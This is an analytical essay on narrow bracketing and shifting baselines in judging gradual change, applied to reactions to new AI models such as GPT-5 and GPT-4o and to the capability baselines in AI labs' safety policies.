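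None of these experiments gave participants a status quo that was itself changing, so they don't show which meaning people would adopt. If people measure outcomes against what they expect, as Kőszegi and Rabin propose, those used to steady progress may well treat its rate as normal. The reversal test works for rates too. Someone who opposes both slowing AI development and speeding it up should be able to explain why the current pace is about right.

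## Judging a series of small changes one at a time

Whether people think of the status quo as a level or a rate, they usually get to decide only on the next step. A town council votes on one building at a time, and an AI company decides on one release at a time. Comparing each step with the last is not an error in itself. People can do it and still keep track of the total, so it takes something more for a large change to go unnoticed.

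### Why correct steps add up

Suppose V(0) is the value of the starting state and V(n) is the value after n steps. Someone who compares each new state with the one before gets a series of differences, and they add up to

(V(1) − V(0)) + (V(2) − V(1)) + … + (V(n) − V(n−1)) = V(n) − V(0)

When the changes in value from each step are added together, every intermediate state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels out. A person who values each step correctly and accepts only improvements must therefore end up better off than she started, even if she has forgotten her starting point.

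Adding up the harm from each step gives the correct total even when harm grows faster than the number of steps. Suppose the harm that fertiliser does to a lake is the square of the number of units in it, so one unit does 1 point of harm and ten units do 100. If a regulator asks how much harm each unit will add to what is already in the lake, her ten answers are 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 19 (100 − 81), and they add up to 100. If she instead asks each time what one unit would do to a clean lake, she always gets 1, and her answers add up to 10. The second total is too low because she ignores the fertiliser already in the lake, since she judges the units one at a time in both cases.

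That mistake is a case of narrow bracketing, which means deciding on each choice separately, without adding up its effects with those of other choices. It doesn't always matter. *Narrow Bracketing in Effort Choices* contains a proof that bracketing has no effect on what a person chooses if her preferences are additive, meaning that for any X and Y

U(X + Y) = U(X) + U(Y)

If every unit of fertiliser did 1 point of harm regardless of how much was already in the lake, the regulator could judge each unit as if the lake were clean and still get the total harm right.

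Valuing a step correctly is hard because its value includes whatever it leads to. If approving one tower makes it difficult for the council to refuse the next, some of the harm from the second tower counts against the first. A person who accepts only immediate improvements can also miss larger gains later. An office that refuses every change that initially makes things worse will never replace an old computer system if switching means a loss of 5 this month and a gain of 20 next year.

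### Splitting a loss under prospect theory

Prospect theory's formula implies that a loss split into small pieces is worse in total than the same loss taken all at once, so it doesn't explain why people put up with losses that arrive gradually. The earlier example of twelve small losses showed this. Similarly, a single loss of 100 has a value of about −129, while ten losses of 10, with full adaptation after each one, add up to about −171.

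Most changes bring gains as well as losses. Suppose a package offers a gain of 200 in convenience and a loss of 100 in privacy, and a person values the two separately and then adds them. If she splits the package into n equal steps, with a gain of G/n and a loss of L/n in each, its total value is

n × ((G/n)^0.88 − 2.25 × (L/n)^0.88) = n^0.12 × (G^0.88 − 2.25 × L^0.88)

Splitting a package into n equal pieces multiplies its value by n^0.12, which makes the value larger in size, whether positive or negative, but never changes its sign. She therefore accepts the package if the gain is more than about 2.5 times the loss, whether it comes in one piece or a thousand.

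This result depends on loss aversion being equally strong for small and large losses. In Zeif and Yechiam's experiments, loss aversion was absent at stakes of around $6 and present at around $100. The last row of the table shows the result under a similar assumption, with a loss aversion coefficient of 1 for each small step and 2.25 for the whole package.

| Package | As one change | As ten equal steps |
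|---|---|---|
| Gain 200, loss 100 | −23.6, reject | −31.1, reject |
| Gain 300, loss 100 | +21.8, accept | +28.8, accept |
| Gain 150, loss 100, no loss aversion for small steps | −47.3, reject | +32.5, accept |

Someone like the person in the last row could accept ten steps in turn and end up with a package she would have refused if offered it all at once. Whether she has made a mistake depends on which reaction she would stand by. She may have been too relaxed about the small losses, or she might have been too frightened of the large one.

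Splitting can also change the decision if the gains and losses arrive on different schedules. A gain of 200 split into ten equal pieces has a value of about 140, which outweighs a single loss of 100. A technology with frequent small benefits and one large cost at the end could therefore look attractive to someone who would reject it if the benefits and the cost came all at once.

The −171 is the sum of what a person feels at each loss, and she may never add it up. If someone asks her after the tenth loss how bad things have become, and she compares her position with where she stood after the ninth, her answer will be −17.

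### How a large total escapes attention

People can't weigh a change they don't notice. Suppose a resident notices traffic noise only when it is at least 3 decibels louder than she is used to. If it rises by 2 decibels a year and she gets used to each rise, she won't notice any of them, and after ten years her street will be 20 decibels louder. If she compared the noise each year with a recording made at the start, she would notice the increase by the second year.

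Tests can also miss small changes. Suppose a test for comparing two AI systems has a typical error of half a point, and each new release improves by 0.4 points. Testers can't reliably tell that rise from no rise, so they may report no significant change for ten releases in a row. With the same test, they would easily detect the 4-point rise from the starting system to the tenth release. Their mistake would be to treat "no significant change" as "no change".

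In *Memory, Attention, and Choice*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2020) present a model in which a price reminds a buyer of similar prices she has paid before, and these form a norm. A price far from the norm surprises her, attracts her attention and has a large effect on her decision. When prices rise slowly, the ones she remembers most easily are close to the current one, so no single increase surprises her much. The model also suggests a remedy, since an old receipt might remind her of the old prices.

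A person can also notice every step and dismiss each one as too small to matter. Suppose a regulator considers only marginal risk, the risk a new system adds to what already exists, and rejects any AI release that would add more than 0.5 percentage points to the yearly risk of a catastrophe. Ten releases come up for review, each adding 0.4 points. The table compares her rule with a 2-point ceiling on total yearly risk, with both starting from zero risk. The last column shows the chance of at least one catastrophe over the next ten years if the risk stayed at that level.

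| Release | Total added risk per year | Limit of 0.5 per release | Ceiling of 2 in total | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 points | Pass | Pass | 3.9% |
| 5 | 2.0 points | Pass | Pass | 18.3% |
| 6 | 2.4 points | Pass | Reject | 21.6% |
| 10 | 4.0 points | Pass | Already stopped | 33.5% |

Under the limit for each release, all ten pass and the yearly risk rises by 4 points. The regulator would have rejected a single release that added 4 points, or even 1. A company that knew the rule could split a dangerous release into several that would each pass.

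The regulator goes wrong because she treats 0.4 points as zero, not because she compares each release with the last. Suppose she instead counted each tenth of a point of added risk as 10 units of harm, and approved a release only if its benefits were greater than its harm. A release that added 0.4 points and brought benefits of 30 would then fail at the first attempt, because its harm would be 40. If every release brought benefits of 50, she would approve all ten, and by her own values she would be right to do so.

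A ceiling also has drawbacks. It blocks the sixth release even if that one would do more good than the first five together, and companies that move early can use up the whole allowance. Somebody also has to estimate the total. But a ceiling doesn't require the regulator to put a price on catastrophe, and it limits the damage if she has been too lenient in judging each step.

Other harms appear only when changes are combined. A company might check an AI system's work with both a human reviewer and an automatic monitor, either of which would catch a serious error. One manager proposes dropping the reviewer because the monitor is there, and another proposes dropping the monitor because the reviewer is there. If both work from last year's description of the system, each can correctly say that removing one safeguard is harmless, and the company ends up with none. An up-to-date moving baseline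 would prevent this, since whoever decided second would see that only one safeguard was left.

The remaining cause is that nobody keeps a running total of the changes. If a different committee approves each step, or each report covers only what is new since the last one, every committee can do its job well without anyone knowing how much has changed in total.

### The penny-jar experiments

Gino and Bazerman's experiments in *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (2009) seem the most directly relevant to unnoticed steps. In research on vision, Simons had found that people often miss gradual changes in front of them. Building on this, Gino and Bazerman asked whether the same was true of dishonesty.

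In the first experiment, 76 people looked at photographs of a jar that held about $10 in pennies, and approved or rejected estimates of the amount. To approve an estimate, they had to sign a statement that they believed it was within 10% of the true amount. They earned 4% of every estimate they approved, but a computer checked one in ten and fined them $5 if an approved estimate was off by more than 10%. One group saw accurate estimates for ten rounds, then a jump to $14 in round 11. The other group saw estimates that rose by about 40 cents a round and reached $14 in the same round. After that, both groups saw the same estimates.

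Three more experiments varied how participants were paid. In one, they received a fixed sum whatever they decided, and in another they earned $1 for each correct decision. The table shows how often participants approved the estimates of about $14.

| Experiment | Participants | After a gradual rise | After a sudden jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Paid to approve | 76 | 52% | 24% |
| 2. Paid to approve | 74 | 43% | 12% |
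| 3. Paid to approve | 73 | 56% | 32% |
| 3. Fixed payment | 75 | 31% | 16% |
| 4. Paid to be correct | 65 | 19% | 3% |

These results are no longer good evidence. In a February 2025 statement on Many Co-Authors' *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed*, a web page about where the paper's data came from, Bazerman wrote that he no longer stands by the paper's claims. He had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper, and it did not confirm the original results. He also reported that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies and that he had never had the raw data. In 2023, other researchers publicly questioned the data in four of Gino's other papers. She has denied falsifying data.

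Even if the results had held up, they would have been hard to interpret. In the second experiment, participants later made their own estimates of the jars' contents and earned money only if they were close. Those who had seen the gradual rise guessed $11.14 on average, compared with $10.23 for the others. So some of them may have been learning from the estimates they saw rather than overlooking dishonesty, much as Graeber and Enke's participants learned from other people's wages.

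The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes a separate experiment on people's own cheating. Participants whose opportunities to cheat started small and gradually grew cheated at double the rate of those in the other conditions. This gives some support to the idea that small steps lead people further than large ones. But a person who has cheated a little may want to justify it by carrying on, and a reviewer judging someone else's conduct has no such motive. The case that people overlook gradual misconduct by others is therefore weak.

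### Failing to add up two choices

The evidence that people fail to add things up is much better than the evidence that they fail to notice them. Tversky and Kahneman devised the classic test in 1981, and Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, repeated it for real money with students in London. Participants had to make two choices:

- a sure gain of £2.40, or a 25% chance of gaining £10
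- a sure loss of £7.50, or a 75% chance of losing £10

Many people take the sure gain and gamble on the loss, as prospect theory predicts for someone who considers each choice alone. Together these choices give a 25% chance of being £2.40 ahead and a 75% chance of being £7.60 behind. The opposite choices give a 25% chance of being £2.50 ahead and a 75% chance of being £7.50 behind, which is 10p better whatever happens.

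Of the 53 participants who faced the two choices for real money, 28% picked the worse combination. Among the 48 who answered hypothetically about sums 100 times as large, 54% did. In a representative American survey, 66% of the 88 people given a dollar version picked the worse combination. The researchers estimated that people considered each choice separately (narrow bracketing) in about 89% of the survey decisions. Education had no significant effect on how often people chose badly.

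Both choices were on the same sheet of paper, and the instructions said that both would count. Distance between the choices doesn't seem to explain the failure either. In another of the survey's problems, 53% of people chose the worse combination when its two parts appeared on one screen, and 44% did when the parts appeared on separate screens with four other tasks in between.

People whose preferences don't follow prospect theory can also make this kind of mistake. Rabin and Weizsäcker proved that, for some pair of unrelated choices, a narrow bracketer will pick a combination that is worse than another she could have had. The only exception is a person who would pay exactly the same amount to avoid a gamble if a fixed sum were added to all its outcomes, and few people are that consistent. Under somewhat stricter assumptions, Rabin and Weizsäcker showed that the same result holds for a person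 who gives even slight weight to each choice on its own.

The two-gamble problem shows that people don't combine their choices, but it can't show what they do instead. In *Revealing choice bracketing*, Ellis and Freeman (2024) designed experiments that could refute narrow bracketing too. They gave Canadian participants two-part tasks in which only the combined result affected anyone's pay. Participants invested in risky assets in one experiment, divided money between two strangers in another, and bought imaginary fruit in the third.

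The fruit experiment is the easiest to follow. Participants earned money according to the formula

pay = 0.4 × (√apples + √oranges)²

which rewards a balanced basket, and they had a table that did the arithmetic. In one round they had 30 tokens for a shop where apples and oranges both cost 3, and 24 tokens for a shop where apples cost 3 and oranges cost 2. The best plan is to buy only apples in the first shop and only oranges in the shop where they are cheap. That gives 10 apples and 12 oranges, worth $17.56. A narrow bracketer tries to balance her basket in each shop. She buys 5 apples and 5 oranges, then 4 apples and 6 oranges, and earns $15.96.

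Across the three experiments, 40–43% of participants made choices consistent with narrow bracketing, and 0–16% made choices consistent with adding everything up. Many fitted neither pattern exactly. When Ellis and Freeman adjusted for how easily each model could fit by chance, narrow bracketing best described 74% of participants.

In the 2020 version of the paper, Ellis and Freeman estimated how much weight each fruit buyer gave to the separate shops and how much to the combined basket. The best fit was complete narrow bracketing for 64% of buyers and complete adding up for 24%, and no buyers fell in a wide range between the two. Ellis and Freeman think this suggests that narrow bracketing is a shortcut, which people may take because they don't see that the parts interact or don't know how to combine them. If so, people might choose differently once somebody did the sum for them.

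### Showing people the total

Rabin and Weizsäcker tested this by giving another 45 students in London the same gambles, but with the outcomes already added up and the four possible combinations presented as a single choice. Nobody picked the combination that was 10p worse, compared with 28% of those who had seen the choices separately. In the American survey, showing the combinations cut the share who picked the worse one from 66% to 6%. In a different problem, it fell from 40% to 3%.

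The improvement was smaller in one case. People chose between no change and an even chance of losing $500 or winning $600, and also between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. About 50% turned down the first gamble and took the second, which left them with an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. The opposite choices would have given them an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning $100. When the researchers laid out the combined outcomes, 29% still chose the version without the chance of winning $100. Rabin and Weizsäcker admit they have no good explanation.

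Seeing a total doesn't necessarily make people more cautious. In *The Consequences of Narrow Framing for Risk-Taking*, Schwaiger, Strucks and Zeisberger (2024) asked 2,245 students in the Netherlands and Austria how much of their money to put into a risky asset. Some decided and saw their results one period at a time. Others made one decision for every three periods and saw three results together.

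In the basic version, the asset had a 33% chance of returning the stake plus 250% and a 67% chance of losing the stake. Someone who invests the same amount three times has only a 30% chance of ending up behind, because one win is larger than two losses combined. A loss-averse person should therefore find the investment more attractive when she looks at three periods together than when she looks at one.

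In all six versions of the experiment, students who decided in blocks of three invested more, by between 0.27 and 0.45 standard deviations. In the most realistic version, with smaller returns that compounded over 30 periods, they invested about 12 percentage points more of their balance. These results conflict with a 2017 study by Beshears and colleagues, which found no such effect with realistic returns, even though one of the six versions used the same returns and compounding as that study. The block group also had to commit to each decision for three periods, so seeing the results together may not be the only reason they took more risk.

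Whether a broad view should encourage or discourage someone depends on how the steps combine. The investors' gains and losses partly cancelled out, so the whole series was less frightening than a single period. In the example of the ten AI releases, each release adds to the yearly risk and none reduces it, so the total of 4 points should look worse than any single increase of 0.4 points. But if the releases also bring benefits, a reviewer who adds up only the risks would also be making a mistake.

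The experiments with combined gambles had an easy answer because one option was as good or better in every case. Someone who learns that ten steps have added 4 points of risk still has to decide whether that is too much. A running total should help her see the change more accurately, but it won't necessarily alarm her more, since one large loss can feel less bad than the same loss split into many small ones.

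## How new AI models are judged against earlier ones

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from more than 50 tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models released since 2023 on one scale. A new model's gain on the index often looks very different depending on whether the baseline moves or stays fixed.

The best-known example is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Several major publications took it as a sign that AI progress was slowing. Whether they were right depends heavily on what they compared it with.

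### GPT-5 from three reference points

GPT-5 scores 150.0 on the index. OpenAI's o3, released less than four months earlier, scores 147.1, and GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 126.2. So GPT-5's gain is 2.9 points measured from o3 and 23.8 points measured from GPT-4.

Many people judged GPT-5 against the leap they expected, which was one as large as that from GPT-3 to GPT-4. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of programming tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take a human. Epoch AI calculates that this length rose 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

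GPT-4 could handle tasks of about five minutes, and GPT-5 could handle tasks of 2 hours 17 minutes, which is 25 times as long. But another 36-fold rise would have brought GPT-5 to about three hours, so anyone who expected the earlier leap to repeat saw a shortfall of about a quarter.

The second leap was smaller than the first, 25-fold instead of 36-fold, but its pace was slightly faster because it took 29 months instead of 34. Task length doubled about every 6.2 months during the second leap, compared with about every 6.6 months during the first.

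### What the critics compared it with

*New Scientist* reported that GPT-5's modest gains suggested a slowdown. The writer, Alex Wilkins, had compared them with the gains from GPT-3 to GPT-4. *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, an article in the AI newsletter *Obsolete*, reports that Wilkins named the first two tests in this table when asked which ones he meant.

| Test | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
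|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44% | 86% | A few points higher |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 0% | 67% | 93.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | No score | 2.8% (GPT-4 Turbo) | 65% |
| METR's task length | 9 seconds | 5 minutes | 2 hours 17 minutes |

GPT-4 had already scored 86% on MMLU, so no later model could gain more than 14 points. Researchers call such a test saturated. HumanEval was close to saturation too, and GPT-5's gain there looks larger if we count failures, which fell from 33% to 6.6%. GPT-5 did much better than GPT-4 on the two measures with more room for improvement.

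The same set of answers can look more or less saturated depending on how researchers score them. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) tested four OpenAI models on 615 business questions. With partial credit, scores rose from 63.9% for GPT-4 Turbo to 84.9% for GPT-5 and 87.2% for GPT-5.4, so progress seemed to be leveling off. When only complete answers counted, the score rose from 13.2% for GPT-4 Turbo to 47.6% for GPT-5.4, still less than half the maximum.

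Obsolete argues that critics went wrong by comparing GPT-5 with rivals only months old, while they remembered GPT-4 as a leap over much older technology. That is probably true of some critics, but not of Wilkins, who compared GPT-5 with GPT-4 itself. His mistake was relying on tests that could no longer show a large gain.

The blogger Zvi collected other reactions in *GPT-5*, and it's often easy to tell what comparison each speaker had in mind. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, said that "people expected to discover something totally new". Peter Gostev called GPT-5 "a relatively iterative change" from o3, but thought it absurd to say there had been no progress in two years. Dean Ball judged that AI had improved more between April 2024 and April 2025 than between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

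In *GPT-5*, the forecaster Wildeford had the clearest reference point of all, a numerical forecast. His model had predicted a task length of 2 hours 54 minutes, with a 90% range from 1.4 to 4.4 hours. The result was 37 minutes short of his central estimate, but he called GPT-5 "very on-trend" and thought it should disappoint only people with unrealistic expectations. A result is less likely to fall short of a forecast with a wide range than of a vague hope for something amazing.

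The name probably raised those hopes further. Wildeford thinks OpenAI should have used the name GPT-5 for o1, its first full reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering). The model released in August 2025 would then have had the same abilities under a more modest name.

Zvi and Obsolete both worried that politicians would draw the wrong lesson from GPT-5. Two days after its release, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". But Zvi points out that Sacks had been making similar arguments since he joined the administration. Sacks used GPT-5 as a talking point, but there is little reason to think it changed his mind.

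### More releases and smaller steps

GPT-4 held first place on Epoch's index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. The second-longest lead, by o1, lasted 98 days. Seventeen models took the lead between February 2024 and June 2026, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks.

Over the same period, progress sped up. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 6 points a year among models without reasoning, and by about 14 points a year once reasoning models arrived in September 2024. If companies released one leading model a year at the earlier rate, each would score about 6 points higher than the last. With a new leader every seven weeks at the later rate, each gain is only about 1.9 points, roughly two thirds smaller, even though yearly progress has more than doubled.

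Actual steps are less regular than that. The table uses Epoch's data from 1 September 2026 to show how far four models were above three baselines at release.

| Model | Gain over the previous leader | Gain over the leader a year earlier | Gain over GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (December 2024) | 6.0 | 16.5 | 16.5 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2.5 | 20.0 | 23.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) | 3.2 | 14.7 | 35.5 |
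| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 0.8 | 15.4 | 36.3 |

Claude Fable 5 beat the previous leader by less than a point, and the 90% ranges of the two scores overlap almost completely, so the index doesn't show which model is better. It does show that Claude Fable 5 is better than GPT-4, whose range ends almost 30 points below Claude Fable 5's. Scores rose 36 points in 17 steps from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5, and more than half of those steps were 2 points or less.

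The Interconnects newsletter article *GPT-5 and the arc of progress* says progress has seemed slow "because model releases are so frequent and each individual step is smaller". The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* likewise describes recent jumps as faster but smaller than those of GPT-4 and the first reasoning models.

That is true of those landmarks, but small steps are not new. The four models that took the lead between GPT-4 and the first reasoning models gained only 0.3 to 1.2 points each. Since o1, the average step has been about 1.8 points. The index therefore shows a few large jumps with many small steps between them, rather than steps getting steadily smaller. People may be comparing every release with the large jumps because those are the ones they remember.

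The acceleration looks real, though it may not extend to everything AI does. Frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is, because the record is updated more often. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) corrected for this by drawing a line between successive record-holders, and its conclusions did not change. Three of its four measures showed a speed-up, but they mostly covered programming and mathematics, where companies can check answers automatically and train on them. The fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts at a coding task and no outside tools, showed no speed-up.

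Comparing new models only with the most recent ones can be misleading, as it would have been in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol both came out in July and scored slightly below Claude Fable 5. By 1 September, before the autumn's releases, the best score hadn't moved for twelve weeks and was nearly 3 points below Epoch's trend line, though still within the predicted range. July's models showed no progress over June's, but Claude Opus 5 was still 14 points ahead of the best model from a year before.

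### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it also removed GPT-4o, the previous default, from ChatGPT for most users. Protests began within hours. One student told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

Altman relented almost immediately. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced the next day, he promised that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o. By mid-August, all paying users could use it as a "legacy" model, according to TechRadar's *I tested ChatGPT-5 vs ChatGPT-4o with 5 prompts* (2025).

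In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead.

The 0.1% figure understates how much people liked GPT-4o. Only paying users could choose it, and Wildeford estimated in August 2025 that about 98% of users paid nothing. If that was still roughly true, 0.1% of all users would be about 5% of those who had the choice. Those users also had to pick GPT-4o from a menu, because the newer model was the default.

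GPT-4o disappointed people when OpenAI released it in May 2024, but they wanted to keep it when OpenAI first withdrew it 15 months later, in August 2025. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, analysed 668,063 Reddit posts about AI systems. After GPT-4o's release, the share of posts complaining that a product fell short of expectations rose by 19.4 percentage points, the largest change in any theme in their data. The model had fallen short of OpenAI's demonstration, which included live voice and video features that most users couldn't yet try.

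Many users who objected to losing GPT-4o gave reasons, although their reaction looks like status quo bias. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 protest posts from 381 accounts. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work. Lai also concludes that taking away people's choice helped turn private complaints into a collective protest. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) examined 150 early posts and found that 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones expressed attachment. Only six of the 150 compared the performance of the old and new models.

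People who post under a protest hashtag aren't typical users. A blind comparison is a better test of bias because people can't favour the familiar model if they don't know which one it is. VentureBeat reported on a website that showed people unlabelled pairs of answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5. The results that users posted were split, so some people evidently preferred GPT-4o's answers even without knowing which model wrote them. But users chose whether to post their results, and comparing single answers can't show how people would judge a model after months of conversation.

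In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested the complaint that newer models had lost their empathy. They ran 14 scripted emotional conversations five times each with GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, and had an AI system score the replies. Average empathy scores were nearly the same, between 8.73 and 8.83 out of 10. The newer models were better at recognising a crisis, but more likely to give advice that should have come from a professional.

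Keeman and Keeman's evidence isn't strong enough to support their conclusion that users mistook this change for a loss of empathy. They tested a smaller model than the full GPT-5, and the scores were so close to the maximum that their scale may have been as saturated as MMLU. Users may have noticed a difference in warmth that the scale couldn't detect.

Older models are also disappearing faster. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* lists GPT-5.1 as retired from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, four months after its release. Developers can still reach many old models. Gostev used one to check his memory of GPT-4 and struggled to find any interesting task it could do. Most people never check, so their idea of an earlier model depends on memory.

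### Studies of how people rate new models

If people get used to better models, they should judge an unchanged model more harshly. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) makes this prediction and attributes harsher ratings to rising standards. It draws on the psychologist Harry Helson's theory that people judge each thing against a pooled average of similar things they have experienced. On this view, using a good model from one company would raise a person's standards for every other company's models too.

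*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) concludes instead that expectations shape users' ratings more than performance does. The two explanations overlap, since people base many of their expectations on the models they have already used.

There is better evidence that people get used to a single system. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a month-long experiment in which 1,996 people rated an AI model after each conversation. Models that behaved more like a friend were appealing at first, but the appeal faded with use. Boredom could explain this, though, and the participants weren't comparing successive models.

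The Reddit study covers many releases, and rising standards alone don't explain its results. After GPT-5 came out, the share of negative posts about OpenAI's models rose by 10.3 percentage points and the share of positive ones fell by 3.5. After Claude 4 came out in May 2025, the share of negative posts about Anthropic's models fell by 10.5 percentage points and the share of positive ones rose by 5.3. Yet Claude Opus 4 was a smaller improvement than GPT-5 on Epoch's index, scoring only 1.2 points above Anthropic's previous best model and 4 points below o3.

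Rahimzadeh and colleagues attribute this largely to Claude Code, a programming tool that became widely available at the same time and let people see immediately what the new model was good for.

The share of Reddit posts about OpenAI that were negative rose from 27% in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025, while the share for Anthropic fell from 49% in late 2023 to 27% in late 2025. If everyone's standards had simply risen with the best models available, posts about Anthropic should have become more negative too. But Claude Code may have attracted a different and happier group of users, so the comparison doesn't rule out rising standards. Reddit users are also more technical than most, and an AI classifier labelled the posts.

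### Which explanations the evidence can separate

Saturated tests, on which models already score near the maximum, partly explain the claim that GPT-5 was a smaller improvement over GPT-4 than GPT-4 was over GPT-3. This explanation is the easiest to check, because other tests of the same models still show large gains. But it can't explain why people who used GPT-5 themselves were unimpressed.

Some of those people were right that the new model was only a small improvement for them, so their judgment needs no psychological explanation. Experts who already had o3 gained little on most measures, and Wildeford mentions a professional mathematician, Daniel Litt, who noticed no real improvement in mathematical work.

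Most ChatGPT users had been using GPT-4o, not o3, so their potential gain was much larger. GPT-5 is about 20 points ahead of GPT-4o on the index. But that score is for GPT-5 reasoning at length, and ChatGPT used an automatic switch to select which version answered each question. The switch was broken for part of the first day, and Altman admitted that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result. The researcher Ethan Mollick complained, in a post that Willison quoted, that even when the switch worked, users sometimes got the best AI available and sometimes one of the worst. At its lowest reasoning setting, GPT-5 ranked below GPT-4.1 on another index. Some disappointed users had therefore received a worse product than the benchmark scores suggest.

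GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, offers a rough test of how much GPT-5's launch and manner mattered. It scored 149.6 on Epoch's index, no better than GPT-5, but Rahimzadeh and colleagues found that sentiment partly recovered after its release. OpenAI says complaints about losing GPT-4o had shaped GPT-5.1's personality. If the main problem in August had been that GPT-5 improved too little in ability, a model with no further gain should not have helped. Having three months to calm down may also have helped.

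Hype and adaptation are much harder to tell apart, because in Kőszegi and Rabin's model both would raise people's expectations. Both were present in August 2025, since Altman had promised something like an adviser with a PhD on any topic and users had seen two years of rapid improvement. The warm response to Claude 4 suggests that people weren't too jaded to enjoy a new model, which counts somewhat against adaptation as the main cause of GPT-5's reception.

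An experiment could show better than reactions on Reddit whether people undervalue new models because they have forgotten the old ones or are disappointed because a company promised them more. Researchers could ask people to rate a new model's answers, after showing a random half of them GPT-4's answers to the same questions. This reminder should raise ratings considerably if people have forgotten the old models, but much less if they are disappointed by the company's promises.

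## Safety rules that use the last model or a dated baseline

People forget what earlier AI models were like, but a written rule can still make them compare new models with those. If a company's safety policy measures every new system against the tools of 2021, even a reviewer who joined last month has to make that comparison. A rule can also limit the comparison to the latest release, even for a reviewer who remembers the 2021 tools well.

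Some rules use a baseline that moves only occasionally. If a safety office orders a full review after a rise of 10 points, the number of reviews in the earlier example of twelve 5-point releases depends on where the office starts measuring.

| The office measures the rise from | Reviews in twelve releases |
|---|---|
| The last release | 0 |
| The last model it reviewed | 6 |
| Level 0 | 11 |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains a rule like the one in the middle row. The policy took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. The company promises an extra risk analysis whenever it releases a model "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. If a slightly more capable model doesn't get this analysis, the baseline stays the same for the next model. Anthropic decides what counts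 as significant, but it also reports on all its public models every three to six months, however small the improvements.

### Measuring from a dated state

Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives novices meaningful help with known biological or chemical threats. The baseline is what novices could do with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches this threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks.

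Anthropic uses 2023 as its baseline for a harder task, the development of new weapons. Its threshold is a model that lets a well-funded team do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a few hundred leading specialists. In a footnote, Anthropic explains "otherwise" as "a world with access only to the best AI models as of 2023".

The baseline's date matters because help from successive models accumulates. Suppose a project takes a team 100 weeks with the old tools, and each of five new models cuts the time by 20% compared with its predecessor. With the fifth model, the project takes about 33 weeks, which is 20% less than with the fourth model but 67% less than with the old tools.

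A dated baseline is hard to test against, though. In January 2024, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* reported that GPT-4 gave experts and students "at most a mild uplift" on tasks related to biological threats. The comparison group had the internet but not GPT-4. To recreate a 2021 baseline today, researchers would have to keep participants away from search engines that answer with AI and find people who had never learned anything from a chatbot.

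The baseline also becomes less useful once models have passed the threshold. Every better model will pass it too, so the result no longer distinguishes one release from the next, and companies need higher thresholds. And if anyone can download a model that gives novices the same help, comparing a new model with the 2021 baseline is a poor guide to what withholding it would achieve.

### The doubling of research speed

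Anthropic has changed the baseline for a separate threshold, which covers AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Anthropic (2026) quotes the February version of the policy, in which the test was whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". The July version drops the dates and requires progress to be twice as fast as "the fastest rate of extended progress" the company has seen without significant help from AI, where "extended" means at least three generations of models. Progress must also be twice as fast as Anthropic would otherwise expect, and automation must plausibly be a large part of the reason.

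In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold improvement. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for an improvement of 9 × 9, or 81-fold. The threshold therefore depends heavily on the baseline. If the fastest stretch without AI help had been 12-fold a year, the threshold would be 144-fold.

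This is still close to a fixed baseline, because AI now does so much of the research that another long period without its help is unlikely. But Anthropic has to judge when that help became significant. A later cut-off can't lower the fastest rate and may raise it, which would make the threshold harder to reach.

The July version also covers the case where progress would have slowed without AI. Suppose the easy discoveries run out and human researchers alone would advance at half the old pace, but AI doubles their speed and brings progress back to the old pace. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold. It argues that the trend might just continue in this case, whereas the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration. That is a reasonable purpose, but it means a company could become heavily dependent on AI for its research without crossing the threshold.

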